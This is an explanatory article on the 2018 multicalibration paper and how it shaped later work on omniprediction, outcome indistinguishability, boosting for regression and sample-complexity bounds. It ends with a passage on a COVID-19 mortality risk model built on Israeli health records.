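# How the 2018 multicalibration paper by Guy Rothblum and co-authors influenced omniprediction and uncertainty quantification

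## What the 2018 multicalibration paper defined and proved

Multicalibration is a standard for predictors, which are functions that give each case a probability that some event will happen. A predictor meets it if, within every group in a chosen collection, the event happens about as often as predicted among the cases given the same probability. The groups may overlap. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim and Omer Reingold of Stanford University and Guy Rothblum of the Weizmann Institute of Science proposed multicalibration as a fairness condition. They posted a first version of the paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, in November 2017, and published the conference version, *Multicalibration*, in July 2018.

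### Where calibration falls short

Calibration is an old requirement for forecasters. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example that on the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. More generally, among all the cases to which a calibrated predictor gives the same value v (a level set), the event should happen in about a fraction v. Such forecasts are easy to act on. Someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught without one should take it whenever the true chance of rain is at least 0.1. If they have only a calibrated forecast to go on, the best rule is still to take the umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.1.

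A forecaster can be calibrated and still be nearly useless. Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster who announces the yearly average every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues treated this as a fairness problem. In their example, a lender predicts whether applicants will repay, and members of a group S are poorer on average than the majority. If the lender gives every member of S the group's average repayment rate, the predictions for S are perfectly calibrated, but members who would certainly repay get the same low score as everyone else in S and go without loans. This can happen without malice, because a model that minimizes average error on mostly-majority data may predict very well for the majority and poorly within S. The refusals may then worsen the group's underrepresentation.

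Calibration on every subset of people, including the creditworthy members of S, would require a perfect prediction for each individual, which no one can learn from a small sample. Rothblum and his co-authors therefore looked for an intermediate requirement. They motivated it with an auditor who, after more outcomes have come in, finds a subpopulation that did better than the model predicted. The learner may have been lazy, or those people may have been lucky. They hold the learner responsible for exactly those groups that a computation of limited size could have identified from the available data, which are the "computationally-identifiable" masses of the paper's title.

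### The definition

In the paper's definitions, p\*(i) is the true probability that the event happens to person i, and f(i) is the prediction. We can observe whether the event happens, but not p\*(i). A predictor is calibrated on a group S with tolerance α if, after excluding at most a fraction α of S, the remaining members who receive each predicted value v have an average true probability within α of v. A predictor is (C, α)-multicalibrated for a collection C of groups if it is calibrated with tolerance α on every group in C.

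The collection C can be very large. The authors have in mind all the groups that can be described by combining a few yes-or-no attributes, or by a small decision tree. The guarantee gets stronger as groups are added to C. But the main theorems assume that each group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, since a random sample has to contain some of its members.

The 2017 version also defines a weaker condition, now usually called multiaccuracy, which only requires predictions to be right on average over each group. Suppose every member of a group repays with probability 0.8, but a model predicts 0.7 for half of them and 0.9 for the other half. The average prediction is right, so the model is accurate on the group, but it isn't calibrated there. It treats similar people differently without any basis in the data.

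### The correction loop

The HKRR algorithm, named after the authors' initials, is the procedure for reaching multicalibration. It starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bands of width λ and then does the following.

1. Take a group S from C and one band, and collect the members of S whose current prediction lies in the band.
2. If these people make up less than a fraction αλ of S, skip them.
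3. Otherwise compare their average prediction with an estimate, from the data, of their true average. If the prediction is off by more than α, shift the prediction of everyone in the set by the estimated gap. If it is off by less than α/2, leave it alone. (In between, either may happen.)
4. Continue through all groups and bands until a complete pass changes nothing, then replace the predictions in each band by their average.

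The ignored fraction comes from step 2. There are only 1/λ bands, so the skipped pieces of S together make up less than an α fraction of S.

To illustrate the loop, suppose a lender has 100 applicants and predicts a 0.5 probability of repayment for each. The 50 with steady jobs repay at a rate of 0.8, and the other 50 repay at a rate of 0.2. The collection C consists of the group of all applicants and the group with steady jobs.

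| | Prediction, steady job | Prediction, no steady job | Mean squared distance from true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| After first correction | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| After second correction | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The check on all applicants passes at first because half of them repay, which matches the prediction of 0.5. The check on applicants with steady jobs shows a gap of 0.3, so the algorithm moves them to 0.8. The check on all applicants then fails, because only those without steady jobs are still at 0.5, and they repay at a rate of 0.2. The errors for the two groups had been cancelling each other out, so fixing one exposed the other, even though C never listed "no steady job" as a group.

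If fixing one group can break the calibration of another, it isn't obvious that the loop ever ends. It does, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the truth by a minimum amount. Suppose a set holding a fraction w of the population has an average prediction that is off by d, and the estimate of its true average is off by η. Shifting the set lowers the mean squared distance from p\* by

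w(d² − η²),

which in the example is 0.5 × 0.3², or 0.045, both times. The algorithm never shifts a set unless d is at least α/2, its estimates are good to within α/4, and step 2 guarantees that w is at least αλγ. The squared distance starts no higher than 1/4 and cannot fall below zero. With λ equal to α, some arithmetic gives a ceiling of 4/(3α⁴γ) corrections. The number of groups does not appear in it at all.

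The finished predictor is a fairly compact chain of instructions of the form "if this person is in S and the current prediction is in this band, add this amount". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state in their first theorem that if a circuit of size s can test membership in each group, then a circuit of size O(s/α⁴γ) computes a multicalibrated predictor, however complicated the true probabilities are.

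The algorithm chooses which sets to examine based on its earlier corrections, which depended on the same sample. Standard guarantees for estimates assume that the sets were chosen in advance, so they don't apply here, and the algorithm might make corrections based on noise in the sample. Drawing a new sample for each estimate would avoid this problem but require much more data. The paper instead uses a tool from differential privacy, the study of how to limit what any single record can reveal. The algorithm submits its current guess for a set's average, and if the guess is good enough, it receives only confirmation, without a new number. This check relies on a mechanism that Rothblum and Moritz Hardt published in 2010.

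### Learning, hardness and accuracy

With that machinery, the algorithm learns a predictor with tolerance 2α from a number of samples of order

log|C| / (α^5.5 γ^1.5).

The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring that number only doubles the bound. It grows much faster as α and γ shrink. At α = γ = 0.1, it is ten million times log|C|, before any constants, for a tolerance of 0.2. This is a worst-case bound and typical data may need far less, but it is not a practical recipe.

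A loop that visits each group in turn takes time proportional to |C|, which is impractical if C is the set of all small decision trees. The paper shows that a weak agnostic learner can find a correction without listing every group. Such a learner finds a rule slightly better than guessing whenever its class contains a clearly better one. For each band, the multicalibration algorithm labels each person in the band with half the difference between prediction and outcome, and everyone else with 0. If the predictor is biased on some group in that band, membership in the group correlates with the labels or their negatives, so the learner will find a rule to use for a correction. That rule may not be a group in C, but correcting along it still brings the predictor closer to the truth.

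Conversely, anyone who can learn multicalibrated predictors for C can build a weak agnostic learner for C, so the two tasks are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Agnostic learning is generally considered hard. Under cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that works for arbitrary collections needs time at least |C|^t for some constant t > 0. Fast learning is therefore guaranteed only when C has structure that a learner can exploit.

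The last theorem concerns accuracy and sets the paper apart from most work on fairness, where protection usually reduces accuracy. For any set of predictors H, there is a multicalibrated predictor f whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds that of the best member of H by less than 6α. The proof adds the level sets of the predictors in H to C. If a predictor h in H gives some set of people the value 0.3 and f is calibrated on that set, then f can differ from 0.3 there only by separating people whose true probabilities differ, apart from errors of order α. A large change to h is therefore a large improvement. This means an existing model can be used as the only member of H and its outputs corrected after training (post-processing) with almost no loss of accuracy, provided α is small. Predicting 1/2 for everybody gives a mean squared distance of at most 0.25, so the theorem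 is uninformative at α = 0.05, where 6α is 0.3.

### How much data it takes

For years nobody knew how many samples multicalibration requires. To compare algorithms, researchers now mostly use expected calibration error. For each group, they measure the gap between each predicted value and the average outcome among group members with that prediction, weight the gap by those members' share of the whole population, and add up the results. The multicalibration error ε is the largest such sum over all groups. This measure is less strict for small groups than the 2018 definition. A group that makes up less than a fraction ε of the population cannot push the error above ε, however inaccurate its predictions are, which matters if the purpose is to protect minorities.

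By this measure, the 2018 algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ samples, according to the conversions in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, an April 2026 paper by Collina and colleagues. Halving the error then requires 128 times as much data. Two later methods need more samples, 1/ε⁸ and 1/ε¹⁰, though their inventors designed them for other error measures and the conversion may overstate what they need. An online algorithm that Gupta and co-authors published in 2022 reduced the requirement to 1/ε⁴.

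Collina and colleagues determined, up to logarithmic factors, how many samples multicalibration needs. If the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, about 1/ε³ samples are enough, and no algorithm can use fewer in general. Plain calibration needs only 1/ε², the number required to estimate a single average. Multicalibration with a fixed list of groups also needs only 1/ε², since k groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells and an algorithm can estimate the average in each. The hard cases consist of about 1/ε points on a line, with true probabilities that rise from left to right, and a modest number of carefully chosen groups. On these, any multicalibrated predictor has to be close to the truth nearly everywhere, so it must estimate roughly 1/ε separate averages at 1/ε² samples each, which gives the 1/ε³ total.

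The algorithm behind that upper bound makes random predictions, so two identical applicants can get different scores, which is odd for a guarantee that began as a fairness condition. In June, Noarov and Roth (2026) gave a deterministic algorithm in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Fixing the random choices in advance does not work in general. They give an example with two equally common types of person, one who never has the event and one who always does. A random predictor gives the first type 1/3 two times in three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second. It is perfectly calibrated, but any fixed choice between 1/3 and 2/3 for each type has a calibration error of at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth instead estimate how often the event happens for each type, with a margin of error that is narrower for types that occur more often in the data, and allow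 the predictor only values near that range. Predictions for common types can then vary only a little, and fixing the random choices for rare types adds little error. Their algorithm achieves the same 1/ε³, while the best earlier deterministic method needed about 1/ε⁶.

Both of these algorithms go through the groups one by one. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, returned in October to the 2018 approach, in which a learner searches the groups. His algorithm uses a standard routine that takes weighted examples and returns the best-fitting rule in a class. It needs about d/ε³ samples, where d (the VC dimension) measures how rich the class is. Earlier methods of this kind had an exponent of 7 or more. Going through the groups explicitly requires only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples, but Okoroafor proves that for rich classes, no method limited to a reasonable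 number of calls to the routine can avoid needing the extra samples. He also shows that for some classes, it is easier to learn a multicalibrated predictor than to measure how far a given predictor is from being multicalibrated.

### Precursors and admitted limits

In the 2018 paper, the authors acknowledge that one of their ideas resembles decomposition lemmas that Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved in 2009 in the theory of pseudorandomness. The idea is that a short chain of simple corrections can stand in for an arbitrarily complicated function. The authors also note a similarity to earlier work on online learning, but say that none of those algorithms applies directly to their problem.

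Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu independently pursued fairness for many overlapping groups at about the same time. Their conditions differ from multicalibration in requiring equal rates of favorable decisions, or equal error rates, across a rich collection of subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that this can conflict with accuracy, and give the example of a company that predicts genetic disease. Tay-Sachs is much more common in the Ashkenazi population than elsewhere, and lowering the predictions for Ashkenazi customers to equalize error rates would help nobody. Multicalibration requires the company to predict well within each population, even if that leaves more false positives in one of them.

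That argument depends on the true probabilities being a fair target, and the authors acknowledge that often they are not. They distinguish bias already in the data from bias that the analysis introduces, and their method addresses only the second. If members of S earn less because of past discrimination, a multicalibrated lender's predictions will accurately reflect the effects of that discrimination. The authors accept that deliberately departing from p\* may then be the right policy.

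The data can also be too limited. Perhaps few members of S received loans, or the lender's records contain nothing that separates the creditworthy members from the rest. In the extreme case where membership in S is the only recorded attribute, a predictor that gives everyone in S the group average is multicalibrated, so multicalibration does not help the creditworthy applicant from the paper's opening example.

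## Omnipredictors, or one predictor for many loss functions

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Omnipredictors* that a multicalibrated predictor supports good decisions under a very wide range of loss functions, including ones that were unknown when the model was trained. This holds even though the 2018 definition of multicalibration does not refer to the decisions people will base on the predictions.

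### Why the loss function matters

A loss function measures how bad each action is for each possible outcome. Machine learning practitioners usually choose one loss function and then search for the model with the lowest average loss. This is awkward if the right loss function is unknown in advance or differs between users. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. A wrong prediction matters much more if the person is about to start work in a nursing home than if they want to go for a stroll.

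With true probabilities there would be no difficulty. Suppose a false positive costs c0 and a false negative (a miss) costs c1. If the probability of the event is p, acting costs (1 − p)c0 on average and not acting costs p·c1, so it is best to act whenever

p ≥ c0/(c0 + c1).

If the predicted risk is 0.3 and each type of error has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.7 for acting and 0.3 for not acting, so the right choice is not to act. If a miss has a loss of 9 instead, the threshold for acting drops from 0.5 to 0.1, as in the umbrella example, and the right choice is to act. Converting the prediction into a decision requires no data or retraining.

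A model trained for one loss function generally can't be converted like this. In one of the paper's examples, each case has two features, x1 and x2, between 0.1 and 1, and the event has probability x1/(x1 + x2). If a miss and a false positive cost the same, the best rule is to act when x1 is at least x2, so a linear model trained for those costs would score cases by x1 − x2. If a miss costs three times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 0.25 and the best rule is to act when 3x1 is at least x2. That boundary is a line with a different slope, and changing the cutoff on x1 − x2 shifts the old line without changing its slope. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either. Cases with features (0.1, 0.5) and (0.6, 1) both score −0.4, but their probabilities are 0.17 and 0.375, so the best rule is to act only on the second.

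The same thing happens with numerical outcomes. If an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise is uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1, the best guess under squared error is the mean, 0.54 (the paper misprints it as 0.45). Under absolute error it is the median, 0.83, and neither number can be computed from the other.

An omnipredictor avoids the problem. Let L be a family of loss functions and C a class of rival rules, each of which maps a person's features x to an action. A predictor f is an (L, C, δ)-omnipredictor if for every loss ℓ in L there is a conversion k such that

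E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ,

where y is the outcome. The rival on the right-hand side can be a different rule for each loss, chosen with full knowledge of the costs, but f has to stay the same. The true probabilities satisfy this for every L and C with δ = 0, but in general nobody can learn them.

The main theorem is that a predictor multicalibrated for C is an omnipredictor for C and all convex losses of bounded slope. (A loss is convex if the loss of the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses.) Squared, absolute and logistic loss qualify. As with multicalibration itself, a weak agnostic learner for C is enough to find such a predictor.

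### Why multicalibration is enough

The proof starts by rewriting multicalibration in terms of covariance. The predictor divides the population into cells, its level sets, and gives everyone in a cell the average outcome there. It is multicalibrated if, within each cell,

|Cov(c(x), y)| ≤ α for every c in C.

If c marks membership in a group (1 for members, 0 for everyone else), this covariance is the group's share of the cell times the gap between the group's event rate and the cell's. It is small if the group makes up little of the cell or the prediction is about right for its members, which is essentially the 2018 condition. But the covariance is also defined when c outputs arbitrary numbers. In the formal version, the bound only has to hold on average over the cells.

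The argument then compares the predictor with a rival rule c, one cell at a time.

1. Replace c's actions with just two numbers: its average action among people in the cell who have the event, and its average among those who don't. For a convex loss, this cannot increase the average loss. No real rule could do this, since it would have to know the outcome, but that only makes the rival stronger.
2. Because c is almost uncorrelated with the outcome in the cell, both numbers are close to c's average over the whole cell (unless one outcome is rare there, in which case it carries little weight). Using the overall average for everyone adds at most 2αB to the loss, where B is the loss function's maximum slope.
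3. The rival now takes the same action for everyone in the cell. If a fraction p of the cell has the event, the best such action is the one that the conversion step picks for a prediction of p.

The converted predictor's loss therefore exceeds the rival's by at most 2αB, or 0.02 if α is 0.01 and B is 1.

For example, a cell might contain 100 people, 30 of whom have the event. A rival rule outputs 0.8 for half of them and 0.2 for the other half, but each half has 15 events, so the rule's distinction carries no information within the cell and only adds error. Its average squared error is 0.34. Giving everyone the rule's average output of 0.5 lowers the error to 0.25, and giving everyone 0.3 lowers it to 0.21.

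The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, so the same predictor also competes with weighted sums of the rules in C, although the error bound grows in proportion to the total weight.

### Where the guarantee stops

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues also give an example in which the guarantee fails. Three fair coins are tossed, and the event happens if the number of heads is even. C consists of all weighted sums of the three coins, plus a constant. No single coin is correlated with the event, so no weighted sum is either, and a predictor that always predicts 1/2 is perfectly multicalibrated for C. The average absolute error is at least 1/2 whatever action we convert that prediction into. But the rule "predict the event if there are at least two heads" is right in six of the eight cases.

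This rule applies a threshold to a weighted sum of coins rather than using the sum itself, so the theorem does not cover it. The example also rules out extending the theorem to non-convex losses. Suppose we move the threshold from the rule into the loss function, making the loss depend only on whether the rule's output is positive. The rival then belongs to C, but the loss is no longer convex, so step 1 of the proof fails.

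### Outcome indistinguishability

A different proof, which also avoids these failures, uses outcome indistinguishability, an idea that Cynthia Dwork, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona introduced in 2021. The definition compares two sets of records. One contains people's actual outcomes, and in the other, each person's outcome is drawn at random using that person's predicted probability. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable if no test in a chosen collection can tell the two sets apart by more than a small margin ε. When the tests may use the prediction as well as the person's features and outcome, outcome indistinguishability is computationally equivalent to multicalibration.

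Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, built the tests out of loss functions. In the simulated records, the predictions are the true probabilities by construction, so the converted predictor does at least as well as any rival. If switching to the real outcomes changes the average loss of both the converted predictor and the rival by at most ε, a condition known as loss outcome indistinguishability (loss OI), then the converted predictor's average loss on real outcomes is at most 2ε higher than the rival's.

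Ordinary calibration ensures that the predictor's own loss hardly changes. For the rival's loss, multiaccuracy is sufficient, but it has to hold for a class of functions built from both the losses and the rules in C. How demanding this is depends on the losses:

- For the losses behind linear and logistic regression, multiaccuracy for C itself will do. These losses have the form g(t) − yt, where t is the rule's output, so changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes the loss by exactly −t.
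- If the rules in C only answer yes or no, multiaccuracy for C is again enough, for any bounded loss, convex or not.
- For non-convex losses of bounded slope and rules with graded outputs, predictions must also be right on average among the people for whom a rule's output falls in a given narrow interval. In the coin example, this would expose the constant prediction of 1/2, because the event always happens when there are exactly two heads.

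The combination of overall calibration and multiaccuracy, called calibrated multiaccuracy, is weaker than multicalibration and takes much less computation to achieve. The algorithm alternates between correcting group averages and recalibrating the whole predictor. Both steps lower the squared error, so the algorithm must eventually stop. If the weak learner's rules have a correlation of at least σ with the remaining errors, the algorithm calls the learner on the order of 1/σ² times, no more than for multiaccuracy alone. The best bound the paper gives for multicalibration is 1/(α²σ⁴). With α and σ both at 0.1, that is 100 calls against a million, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds, so the real gap may be smaller.

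### Is multicalibration necessary?

Multicalibration is sufficient for omniprediction with convex losses, but it may be stronger than necessary. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, studied a harder version of omniprediction, in which an adversary may choose a different loss function and rival for each predicted value, such as one pair for everyone who received 0.3 and another for everyone who received 0.7. A predictor that still does at least as well as these rivals is a swap omnipredictor. Swap multicalibration similarly lets the adversary choose a different group for each predicted value.

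They proved that the two swap notions are equivalent for convex losses, with error terms that degrade at most quadratically. Ordinary multicalibration is close to the swap version, because rounding the predictions of a multicalibrated predictor makes it swap multicalibrated, though an error of α may grow to the order of α^(1/3). The HKRR algorithm achieves the swap version without rounding. Multicalibration therefore corresponds to a stronger guarantee than omniprediction.

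In October 2026, *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) made clear how large this difference in strength is by showing that an omnipredictor need not even be right on average. In the coin example, always predicting 1/2 gives a perfect omnipredictor for convex losses and weighted sums of the coins. A predictor that instead outputs 1 whenever the number of heads is even, and 1/2 otherwise, is still a perfect omnipredictor, because moving a prediction towards the true probability never increases the expected loss of the converted action. But its average prediction is 3/4, and the event happens half the time. Similar examples exist whenever the outcomes follow a pattern that no rule in C can predict much better than chance.

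Casacuberta and colleagues proved that loss OI, by contrast, does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy, provided some action has the same loss for both outcomes (such as a guess of 1/2 under squared error). A lender or hospital that wants the fairness guarantee of the 2018 paper therefore has to ask for it directly, because an omnipredictor may not provide it.

### What it costs in data

Early omniprediction algorithms needed enormous samples. The loss OI procedure of 2022 had a bound of order 1/ε¹⁰ for an error of ε, while minimizing a single loss takes about 1/ε². Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, closed this gap almost completely. Their method needs about d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, where d measures the richness of a class built from the losses and rules. It covers all convex losses, all losses of bounded slope and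 all proper losses, as long as they are bounded. (A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes its expected value.)

The improvement comes from requiring a weaker form of calibration. Suppose predictions of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and so on are alternately a little too high and a little too low. The usual calibration error adds up the sizes of all these gaps. Okoroafor and colleagues instead compare the total error below each threshold with the total error above it, so most of the gaps cancel out. This condition, which they call proper calibration, is enough because every proper loss is a mixture of simple losses with one threshold each. For example, small alternating errors around 0.5 don't affect a user who only cares whether the risk exceeds 0.1.

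The method has two drawbacks: the predictor is random, and the algorithm has to go through the rules one by one. A faster version, which searches the class with a standard fitting routine, needs about d/ε⁴ samples, and the paper leaves open whether fewer would suffice.

They also treat online forecasting, where cases arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose the outcomes. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best rule in hindsight. After T rounds against a finite class H, the regret is about √(T log|H|) for all the losses at once, which matches the best possible regret for a single loss up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 260, or 0.026 per round, before constants. Full calibration could not give this bound, because no online algorithm can achieve full calibration at a √T rate. An earlier method by Garg and co-authors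 provides the stronger swap guarantee online, but its regret grows as T^(3/4).

In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) proved that achieving omniprediction through multicalibration takes more samples than necessary. Even for a single, very simple test function, no method can guarantee both calibration and multiaccuracy with an error below the order of n^(−2/5) from n samples, whereas omniprediction has an error of order n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 therefore requires 100,000 samples instead of 10,000. The two requirements conflict because checking calibration takes many cases with the same prediction, so the predictor should use few distinct values, but multiaccuracy may require many. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that this result depends on measuring calibration by the usual expected calibration error, and the conflict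 disappears with proper calibration.

Gibbs and Tibshirani also gave a deterministic algorithm with the optimal rate for proper losses, which partly answered a question that Okoroafor and his co-authors had raised. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* constructs deterministic omnipredictors differently, using outcome indistinguishability tests. Other work goes beyond yes-or-no outcomes. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) covers numerical outcomes, for which a full description of the distribution would be too long, and *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) covers outcomes in several categories.

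### Who contributed what

*Omnipredictors* credits the 2018 paper as the source of multicalibration, but it also credits earlier work on boosting, which combines many weak rules into one strong predictor. One branch of boosting, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour in 1999 and by Mansour and David McAllester in 2002, does this by repeatedly dividing the population into cells. In a 2004 version, Adam Kalai, who later co-wrote *Omnipredictors*, split a cell whenever some rule had a covariance of at least α with the outcome there. When no such rule is left, the cells are multicalibrated by definition. These algorithms had been producing multicalibrated predictors for more than a decade before the 2018 paper defined the term. Their inventors did not know how much the output guaranteed, since the earlier analyses were mostly about classification error.

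Omniprediction has other precursors. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that the Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm, a 1955 method for fitting an increasing curve to data, yields an omnipredictor for proper losses when the rivals are increasing transformations of a given score. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) reports that online learning researchers had strong simultaneous guarantees for certain families of losses before the word "omniprediction" existed.

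Reingold co-wrote both the 2018 paper and *Omnipredictors*. Rothblum co-wrote only the 2018 paper, so he contributed to the original omniprediction theorem indirectly, by helping to define multicalibration, which the theorem relies on. He contributed more directly through his work on outcome indistinguishability, which the loss OI proof and the algorithms of Okoroafor and colleagues build on.

Rothblum also worked with Gal Yona on multi-group learning, which seeks a single predictor that does nearly as well in each of many groups as the best rule for that group. This is hard when groups overlap, because the best rules for two groups may conflict for someone who belongs to both. According to Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, Rothblum and Yona's 2021 method fixes a loss function and constructs a family of tests from it. If the predictor fails to minimize the loss in some group, one of the tests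 can distinguish its predictions from the true probabilities. Loss OI uses much the same technique. Unlike omnipredictors, Rothblum and Yona's method can handle losses that are not simple averages over individuals, but the loss has to be known before training.

*Omnipredictors* shows that a predictor multicalibrated for every combination of a group and a rule is an omnipredictor within each group, with an error that grows as the group gets smaller. For example, a predictor multicalibrated for decision trees of depth five is an omnipredictor within every group that a tree of depth two can describe, when compared with trees of depth three. *Panprediction* (2025) covers many losses and many groups in a single definition.

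### Tests on data

Nearly all of this work is theoretical, and tests on real data seem to be rare. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues tried their calibrated multiaccuracy algorithm on synthetic clusters of points and compared it with linear models fitted separately to each loss. In the two-dimensional test, lower numbers being better, they found:

| Loss | Linear model fitted to that loss | Linear model fitted to squared error | Calibrated multiaccuracy |
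|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Absolute | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Logarithmic | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.635 |

The model fitted to squared error did badly on logarithmic loss, as the theory suggests, while the single calibrated and multiaccurate predictor came close to the specialized models or beat them, except on exponential loss. But this test used unlimited data, which real applications lack. The same researchers report that a related multicalibration algorithm in their earlier work often needed too many samples to be practical on medium-sized real datasets.

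Gibbs and Tibshirani used simulations and a real sales forecasting dataset. The boosting methods, which reach omniprediction through multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy, did worse than the methods that target it directly. One dataset is weak evidence, but the result agrees with their lower bound.

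## Multicalibration as boosting, and its record on real data

Like boosting, the 2018 correction loop repeatedly corrects a model with simple rules. In *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) gave a single algorithm that does both multicalibration and boosting when accuracy is measured by squared error.

### A regression in every level set

The LSBoost algorithm starts from any model and a class H of simple rules, such as linear functions or small regression trees. The class must be closed under rescaling and adding a constant, as linear functions and trees are.

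1. Divide the population into the level sets of the current model.
2. In each level set, run an ordinary regression to find the rule in H with the lowest squared error there.
3. Replace the predictions in the level set with that rule's outputs, rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/m.
4. If the round lowered the overall squared error by at least a fixed amount, start another. If not, stop and return the model from before this round.

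Suppose there are four equally common types of loan applicant, defined by whether they have a steady job and whether they have savings, and only those with both repay. Every prediction starts at 0.5, H contains the linear functions of the two features, and m is 4.

| Applicant | Repays | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job and savings | Always | 0.75 | 1 |
| Steady job only | Never | 0.25 | 0 |
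| Savings only | Never | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | Never | 0 | 0 |

The first regression predicts −0.25, plus 0.5 for a job and 0.5 for savings, and rounding raises the lowest value to 0. Nobody with a prediction of 0.25 repays and everybody with 0.75 does, so fitting a separate regression to each level set in the second round makes every prediction exactly right, which no single linear function could do.

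The result is multicalibrated because of an equivalence that Globus-Harris and colleagues prove first. A model f is multicalibrated for H exactly when, for every predicted value v,

E[(f(x) − y)² | f(x) = v] ≤ min over h in H of E[(h(x) − y)² | f(x) = v].

This means that no rule in H has a lower squared error than the model's constant prediction within any of the model's level sets. If some h is correlated with the remaining errors y − v in a level set, adding a small multiple of h to v lowers the squared error there. Conversely, if h has a squared error lower by α than a calibrated model's in some level set, the average of h(x)(y − v) there is at least α/2. So when the regressions stop finding improvements, the model is multicalibrated, apart from small errors due to rounding and the stopping rule.

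Standard gradient boosting fits each new rule to the current model's errors, so it relabels the examples every round. LSBoost instead always fits the original outcomes, on subsets of the data. Earlier analyses of boosting for regression implicitly assumed that a perfect model exists. Fitting the original outcomes made it easier to state what the rules must be capable of without that assumption.

### When multicalibration gives the best possible predictor

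Multicalibration alone doesn't make a predictor accurate. If the class H consists of many randomly chosen groups, predicting the overall average for everyone is approximately multicalibrated. In 2021, Burhanpurkar and co-authors asked which classes H rule this out. They showed that it is enough for H to contain the level sets of the true probabilities, or finer divisions of them, which is close to assuming that the problem is already solved.

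Globus-Harris and colleagues found the exact condition on H under which every predictor that is multicalibrated for H is as accurate as the true probabilities. This weak learning condition requires that, in any subset of the population where the true probabilities have a lower squared error than the best constant prediction, H contains a rule that also beats the constant, by however little. If H does not satisfy the condition, some predictor that is multicalibrated for H is less accurate than the true probabilities.

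The condition holds in the loan example because applicants with both features score higher on "job plus savings" than anyone else in whatever subset we pick. It fails in the earlier coin example, where the coins determine the outcome but no weighted sum of them predicts it better than a constant 1/2.

An approximate version requires H to beat the constant by more than γ only where the true probabilities do. LSBoost then stops within 2/γ² rounds, with a squared error at most 2γ above the optimum. For γ = 0.01, the worst case is 20,000 rounds and an excess error of 0.02. Because the condition refers to the true probabilities, nobody can check it directly on real data. A more modest version requires that H contain an improvement wherever a second class C does. Multicalibration for H then implies multicalibration for C, and an error no higher than that of the best rule in C.

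The paper credits Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with defining multicalibration, and later work, including *Omnipredictors*, with extending it from groups to arbitrary numerical rules. It attributes the link between calibration and regret to a 1999 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the boosting view beyond squared error by replacing y − v with the slope of another loss function, such as logistic loss or the pinball loss used to predict quantiles.

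### Two studies on Israeli health records

Rothblum helped apply the method to patients in two studies led by Noam Barda. He was the eleventh of fifteen authors on the first and the third of eight on the second. Both studies used records from Clalit Health Services, which insures more than half of Israel's population.

The first began before Israel had data on COVID-19 patients. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, trained and tested a model on 1,050,000 Clalit members to predict severe respiratory infection or sepsis, in the hope that the same people would be vulnerable to the new disease. To turn these risks into probabilities of dying from COVID-19, they took Chinese death rates by age group and by sex, the only representative figures they had, and adjusted them to Israel's demographics. They then used the correction loop to shift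 the model's predictions until the average for each group was within 1% of its target.

Clalit began using the model in mid-March 2020, around the time of the country's first COVID-19 death. Members with a predicted risk of at least 10% got phone calls from their care providers, and those with a risk of 5% or more got text messages. Doctors also used the predictions to decide whom to test first and whether confirmed patients needed a hospital bed.

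The researchers later checked the model against 4,179 confirmed patients, 143 of whom had died. The model gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor about 94% of the time. The table compares the model with the high-risk criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which cover everyone over 65 and anyone with one of several conditions.

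| | Share of patients marked high-risk | Share of deaths among them | Death rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, risk of 5% or more | 15% | 88% | 20% |
| CDC criteria | 40% | 98% | 8% |

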